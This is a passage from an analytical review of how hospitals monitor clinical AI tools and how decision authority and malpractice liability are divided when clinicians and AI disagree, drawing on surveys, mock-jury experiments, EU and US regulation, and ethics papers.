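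Technical staff can discover that a model has become badly calibrated, meaning that its stated risks no longer match how often the event happens. Such a model may still rank sicker patients above healthier ones but give a 40% risk to people whose real risk is 20%. El Arab and colleagues report a study in which calibration worsened while the ranking stayed fairly stable. A doctor looking at one patient marked "40%" cannot notice the error, because either outcome is compatible with that number.

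But technical staff on their own can't interpret a change in override rates. The clinician in the earlier invented example is right in 80% of cases when working alone, has A and R both at 65%, and works with an AI that is right in 90% of cases. This clinician overrides the AI 115 times in 1,000 cases. One month the figure rises to 160. The table gives two possible causes.

| | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Clinician was right | AI was right |
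|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 115 | 52 | 63 |
| The AI's error rate doubles to 20% | 160 | 104 | 56 |
| The AI is unchanged, but A falls to 40% because the clinician trusts it less | 160 | 52 | 108 |

An analyst would see the same 160 whether the AI had deteriorated or the clinician had become too suspicious. A specialist who read 100 of the overridden cases would find the clinician right in about 65 in the first situation and about 33 in the second. In the first, the hospital should repair the AI or switch it off. In the second, switching it off would remove advice that was mostly good. The specialist should read the cases without knowing which answer came from the AI, or their trust or distrust of it will affect the count.

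Some hospitals have begun to interpret disagreements this way. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist for British hospitals, developed partly from a study of cases where clinicians and fracture-detection software disagreed.

Specialists need technical staff to find out how far a problem extends. A radiologist may notice the same faint streak on three scans that the AI wrongly flagged. Someone with access to the logs can then pull up every scan from that machine and check whether the problem began with a software update.

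Technical staff may also be able to adjust a model's risk scores to match local results. But *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that this statistical correction isn't enough, and that clinicians must check that the adapted model makes clinical sense. If a ward has stopped recording breathing rates properly, for instance, adjusting the scores will only fit the model to bad data.

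### How much monitoring happens

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they monitor it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using such models in 2024. Of those, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, including 58% that had done so for all or most. Another 18% didn't know. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, so if that person didn't know, there was probably little monitoring.

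The answers don't show how good the monitoring was, because a hospital could say yes whether it audits 400 cases a month or someone there once read the supplier's report. About half of the hospitals didn't respond, and although Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size and type, hospitals with something to report may have been more willing to respond.

The division of labour also looks uneven. Two-thirds of the hospitals with predictive AI made a special committee accountable for evaluating it, and 60% named department leaders, but only 41% named IT staff. Committees can monitor only the software they know about, and *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 industry survey in which 84% of American health systems had an AI steering committee but 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools in use. Others may keep a list by hand, but it soon goes out of date when suppliers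 add AI to software the hospital already has.

An earlier survey of medical imaging was less encouraging. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of hospitals used AI imaging tools in 2022 but did little comprehensive piloting or monitoring of them.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. It reports that nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes well beyond this finding, because a paper about building a model may not mention a committee that took over afterwards. Yesil also doesn't name the review or explain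 how its studies were chosen. The result fits the survey in one respect, since a hospital can monitor a model's accuracy without giving practising clinicians any regular part in it.

National reporting also leaves failures undetected. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but clinicians don't have to. Price cites a study of reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports, and most reports described the error only as a "malfunction". If a device steadily becomes less accurate for one group of patients, there may never be a single event that anyone would think to report.

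### Has monitoring caught a failure first?

The clearest case is still the cost-prediction software, in which Obermeyer and colleagues used thousands of patients' records to find a racial bias that doctors had mostly failed to correct. The study shows that someone with all the records can see failures that doctors treating individual patients cannot. But it was a single research project on software already in wide use, so it isn't evidence that hospitals routinely check for such failures.

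Kwong's silent trial revealed the model's failure before any clinician could have encountered it. Silent trials are designed to do this, so the trial is a poor test of whether hospitals or individual clinicians notice failures first.

The studies of tools in daily use are harder to interpret. El Arab and colleagues describe one in which monitoring linked false alarms to particular makes of scanner and image flaws. In another, staff tracked images that never reached the right software, then changed the routing rules and replaced a model. Radiologists could easily overlook such routing failures, because an unmarked scan may look the same whether the AI cleared it or never received it. A third study, by Thomas and colleagues, followed software that assesses skin lesions. Consultants gave second opinions, and staff tracked patients who came back, which can reveal a missed cancer even if the patient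 returns to a different doctor.

El Arab and colleagues don't establish whether clinicians had already noticed any of these problems. Some successes probably also go unreported, because a hospital that fixes a faulty tool has little reason to publish the fact. There is good evidence that institutions can find hidden failures, but little that their routine monitoring finds them before clinicians do.

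### Hospitals that can't do it alone

Price objects that local governance takes expertise, infrastructure and staff that many smaller or poorer hospitals don't have. According to The Regulatory Review, he argues that these hospitals rely on their clinicians instead, which puts the burden back on the people monitoring was supposed to relieve. Part of the problem is that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring.

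In Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*, Mello says that hospitals are adopting AI tools "faster than they can realistically evaluate them". In their guidance, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI ask hospitals to test models on local patients and monitor them continuously (OR Manager, 2025). The legal scholars whose article OR Manager summarises think this may be only an aspiration for many hospitals.

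Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model quickly on rare complications, and money can't solve that. To test a model on 100 patients who develop a complication that affects 2% of admissions, a hospital needs about 5,000 admissions. A large hospital might have that many in a month, but one with 300 admissions a month would need nearly 17 months, by which time the supplier may have changed the model.

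Shared testing services are one possible solution. Price reports that the Coalition for Health AI recommends a national network of assurance laboratories to test models and keep monitoring them in different settings. Twenty hospitals with 300 admissions each could supply the 5,000 patients in less than a month. However, pooled figures can hide a fault in one hospital's scanner. A shared service could do the statistics, but staff at each hospital would still have to review unusual cases and report changes in equipment or practice.

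Another option is to give vendors more of the duty to monitor clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA wants developers, healthcare organisations and physicians each to be responsible for their own part. Vendors are well placed to monitor because many hospitals use their models. In Chang's survey, 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. A company with hundreds of such customers could notice a decline in performance long before any single hospital did, but it would be judging its own product. Researchers at a hospital found the Epic Sepsis Model's poor results by testing it independently, so vendors should probably also have to let outsiders check their figures.

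A small hospital can also limit its monitoring work by watching newly authorised tools most closely, or by letting larger hospitals use them first. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. If a hospital can't monitor a high-risk tool and nobody else will, the safest choice may be not to buy it.

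### What would show that patients benefit

El Arab and colleagues found almost no trials of monitoring itself. Evidence about the tools is also scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025 and found only three with an evaluation that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

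In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign half of a group of hospitals using the same AI tool to a monitoring service with the power to correct the tool or switch it off, while the rest kept their usual arrangements. They would count missed diagnoses, needless treatments and deaths in both groups, and measure the staff time that monitoring took from other work.

Serious failures are uncommon, which makes a trial difficult. If one hospital in ten has such a failure each year, about four will occur in a one-year trial with 40 hospitals, or two in each group. That is far too few to detect a difference in patients' outcomes, so the trial would need hundreds of hospitals or many years.

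Researchers could get a partial answer more quickly by simulating failures. They would give the monitoring team a copy of the AI's results with extra errors added, while clinicians continued to see the real results, and record how long the team took to notice and what it decided to do. In the example at the start of this section, the update produces about 200 extra wrong results a month, so a team that noticed after one month instead of six would prevent about 1,000. To estimate the harm avoided, researchers would also need to know how many of those 1,000 the clinicians would have caught anyway, which they can measure with planted errors.

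## Who decides and who is liable when clinician and AI disagree?

If AI software flags bleeding on a head scan and the radiologist sees none, the radiologist normally has the final say and answers for the result. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, radiologists are responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI. There is little precedent for holding the organisations behind language models liable.

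### What European law requires of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that makes a high-risk system and the hospital that uses it. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
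- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

These duties resemble the conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for human judgement to work as a safeguard, but the Act does not specify how much clinical skill counts as competence or whether "support" includes enough time. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan also suggested that awareness of automation bias is weak protection against it.

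Neither article applies to high-risk medical AI yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Act's own list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Medical devices belong to the second group, though RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, notes that the simplest self-certified devices don't count as high-risk.

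Makers and users of AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Hospitals may need the extra time to prepare for the other duties, because only 26% of hospital representatives in a survey cited by Dennstädt and colleagues felt ready for the Act. The rules could also change again, because the European Commission has proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act with far lighter requirements, according to Osborne Clarke, another law firm. If the EU adopts the proposal, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply directly to most medical AI.

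### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

In the United States, the FDA oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from that definition if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

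The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies these conditions. Software that looks for bleeding on head scans remains a device because it analyses images. A program that reads a patient's record, suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline behind the suggestion could fall outside device regulation, leaving review to the prescribing doctor instead of the FDA.

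Experiments only partly support this assumption. Physicians who could read CORA's sources nearly always resisted a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it, but usually accepted it when one did. Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists less likely to repeat its wrong diagnoses. Being able to review the basis for advice seems to help doctors reject unsupported answers more than plausible wrong ones. The legal condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a product can satisfy it even if its users miss most of its errors.

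### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overruled the AI

Doctors also have to consider what might happen in court. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage; in the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error rate (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

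In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

In both of the study's cases, the radiologist had made a serious mistake and the AI had been right. The study therefore doesn't show how jurors would treat a doctor who had good reasons for overruling the AI, although the headline on Bettelheim's article could suggest that jurors punish disagreement itself.

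Earlier experiments also varied the quality of the advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer to 2,000 American adults. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version, so the AI's advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

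*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. It included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
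|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. Doctors who rejected nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose got no clear advantage from doing so. A specialist who departs from standard care because a patient is unusual may therefore be most exposed to liability when an AI has recommended the standard treatment. Yet under the safeguard view, noticing that a patient is unusual is one of a specialist's main tasks.

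Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The American figures so far show no sign of this. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023, though the two samples came from different survey companies, so attitudes may not have changed that much.

### Four ways a disagreement can end

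A clinician who disagrees with an AI can follow or override it, and the AI can be right or wrong. The percentages below come from the brain-bleed case.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows it | The patient gets the right care, and there is little to sue over. | The patient may come to harm. 50% of mock jurors sided with the patient when radiologist and AI had both missed the bleed. |
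| Clinician overrides it | The patient may come to harm. 72.9% sided with the patient. | The clinician has protected the patient. There is little to sue over, and often nobody notices. |

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 55% chance that their own choice of treatment is right and a 45% chance that the AI's is. Suppose also that either mistake would do equal harm and lead to a lawsuit, which the doctor would lose at the rates in the table. If the doctor overrides the AI, the chance of harm is 45% and the chance of then losing the lawsuit is 72.9%, so the overall chance of losing a lawsuit is about 33%. If the doctor follows the AI, the chance of harm rises to 55% but the chance of then losing falls to 50%, so the overall chance is about 28%. Overriding is therefore better for the patient but legally riskier for the doctor, who would have to be about 59% sure of their own choice before overriding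 became the legally safer option.

The incentive to defer is stronger when following the AI only means ordering another test. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 1,000 AI flags on chest scans and is right about 998 of them. Those 998 patients avoid an unnecessary test, but few will ever know it. The other two have cancer, and each could sue, in which case the jury would learn that the AI had found the tumour. Following up every flag would protect the radiologist but subject the 998 to unnecessary tests. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

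When an AI finds nothing wrong, doctors have an incentive to do less. Jurors were, if anything, slightly more lenient towards a radiologist who missed a bleed when the AI had missed it too, so a radiologist with a vague suspicion has little legal reason to look again.

These experiments tested how people judge doctors, not how doctors act as a result. Participants read short descriptions alone, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims settle before trial. Experts also don't always give in to the pressure. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial often overruled the AI's most urgent flags, but Sweden compensates injured patients mainly through no-fault insurance, so they may have less to fear from a missed cancer than American radiologists do.

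Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer might reduce the legal risk. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by Bernstein's group, 282 participants judged another case in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Using 52.9% instead of 72.9% in the example above, the doctor would need to be only about 51% sure for overriding to be legally safer. The second reading did not help the patient in the story, though, and participants may have been rewarding visible effort.

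Telling jurors about the AI's error rate also helped radiologists. In the case where the radiologist and the AI had both missed a brain bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third when participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Learning the error rate also made participants more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Doctors can use this defence only if someone has measured the error rate and disclosed it.

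### Should the doctor defer, overrule or ask someone else?

The legally safest choice may not be the right one. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines the ethical question through an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, so drugs that prevent clotting are risky, and guidelines do not settle whether to give them. An AI that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose, while Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give none and watch the patient closely.

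Some philosophers think Dr Parker should defer to the AI. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who knows an AI is better at reaching the right answer ought to adopt its answer, though they worry about the effect on patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of AI superiority are often inflated, and that Dr Parker has evidence the AI lacks, namely that the patient looks stable and is afraid of the drugs after a bad experience. The first objection is getting weaker, because AI alone has matched or beaten physicians in several recent tests on written cases. The second holds even if the AI is extremely accurate, because it can still give bad advice when it lacks an important fact about the patient.

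Many laws and guidelines instead give the human the power to overrule the AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that these rules don't explain when to use that power. They also think a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice is too narrow, since Dr Parker might consider the advice and then give a short course of the drugs. Such a compromise is sensible when the amount of treatment can be adjusted, as in the sepsis experiment, where physicians often chose a dose close to the recommended one. It is less useful to a radiologist who has to report whether a scan shows bleeding.

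Kempt and Nagel propose that a second physician review the case whenever the AI contradicts the first. For Dr Parker's patient, that could delay urgent treatment, and the second physician might suggest a third plan. The rule also requires no review when the doctor and AI agree, although both may be wrong. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such "false confirmation" affects 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on the accuracy of the clinician and the AI. Explanations did not meaningfully reduce it.

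Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure can handle every disagreement, because the causes differ, and that a disagreement can usefully signal real uncertainty. I think they are right about the causes but too quick to give up on procedures. A hospital's procedure could start with the doctor finding out why they and the AI disagree. If the doctor has a fact that the AI lacked, the doctor should normally decide. If the doctor's reading of an image differs from the AI's output for the same image, a second reader is worth the delay unless the patient can't wait. If the disagreement is over whether a clot is worse than a bleed, the patient's own view should count most. A written procedure would also let a court judge whether the doctor followed it, which is a better test than whether the doctor obeyed the software.

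### The case for sharing liability

Doctors can reasonably object to being blamed for systems they cannot verify. A triage system might misjudge how ill a patient is without the doctor knowing, or an AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) uses both examples to explain why the AMA wants vendors, and sometimes hospitals that require a tool, to be liable for the harm the tool causes.

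At present, the promise of human oversight can protect the vendor from liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted in Bettelheim's article on mock juries found that people consistently held physicians more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that because clinicians appear to control the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

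Under shared liability, each party would answer for what it controls. Suppose a vendor's update makes head-scan software miss more small bleeds. The vendor warns its customers, but the hospital doesn't pass the warning on, and a radiologist misses a bleed on a scan that the software has cleared. If the bleed was faint and the hospital gave radiologists only twenty seconds per scan, most of the responsibility should fall on the hospital. If the vendor had known about the problem and kept quiet, more should fall on the vendor. If the bleed was obvious and the radiologist had approved the report without opening the scan, the radiologist should answer for that.

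The main practical advantage is that the parties who can reduce the error rate would have a financial reason to do so, whereas a radiologist can't retrain the model or hire more staff. The drawback is that an injured patient may face three defendants who blame one another, and may have to prove a fault in a model that nobody can fully explain. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but responsibility varies from case to case.

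### The case for keeping it with the clinician

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that moral responsibility cannot pass from the clinician to software. A doctor publicly commits to acting for the patient's good, has to justify why a treatment is right for that person, and can respond to the patient's suffering, and software can do none of this. They also think that a doctor who refuses a proven tool without good reason fails in that responsibility.

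This is a good reason for doctors to remain responsible for their own decisions, but it doesn't show that they should take all the blame for a bad one. The people who sold the software, installed it and set the radiologist's workload can also be morally responsible, even though the software can't. Omeljančiuk and colleagues themselves want clinicians to keep their authority and forced automation to be banned, which hospitals and vendors would have to put into practice.

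A better practical argument for holding the clinician solely liable is that the clinician is often the last person who can stop a mistake, and might check less carefully with complete legal protection. Sole liability is also simpler for the patient, who knows whom to sue. In a European survey of radiologists cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

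I find the case for sharing liability stronger, provided clinicians remain liable for ignoring what they could reasonably have seen. Full immunity for clinicians would weaken the check that patients depend on. Sole liability holds clinicians responsible for faults they can't detect, and the mock-jury results suggest that it also gives them a reason to defer to the AI even when they think it is wrong.

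If an AI acts without a clinician, someone else has to answer for its mistakes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would let states license companies to provide care through AI. The company would have a legal relationship with the patient, as a doctor does. To get a full licence, it would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". But if a state took more than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.
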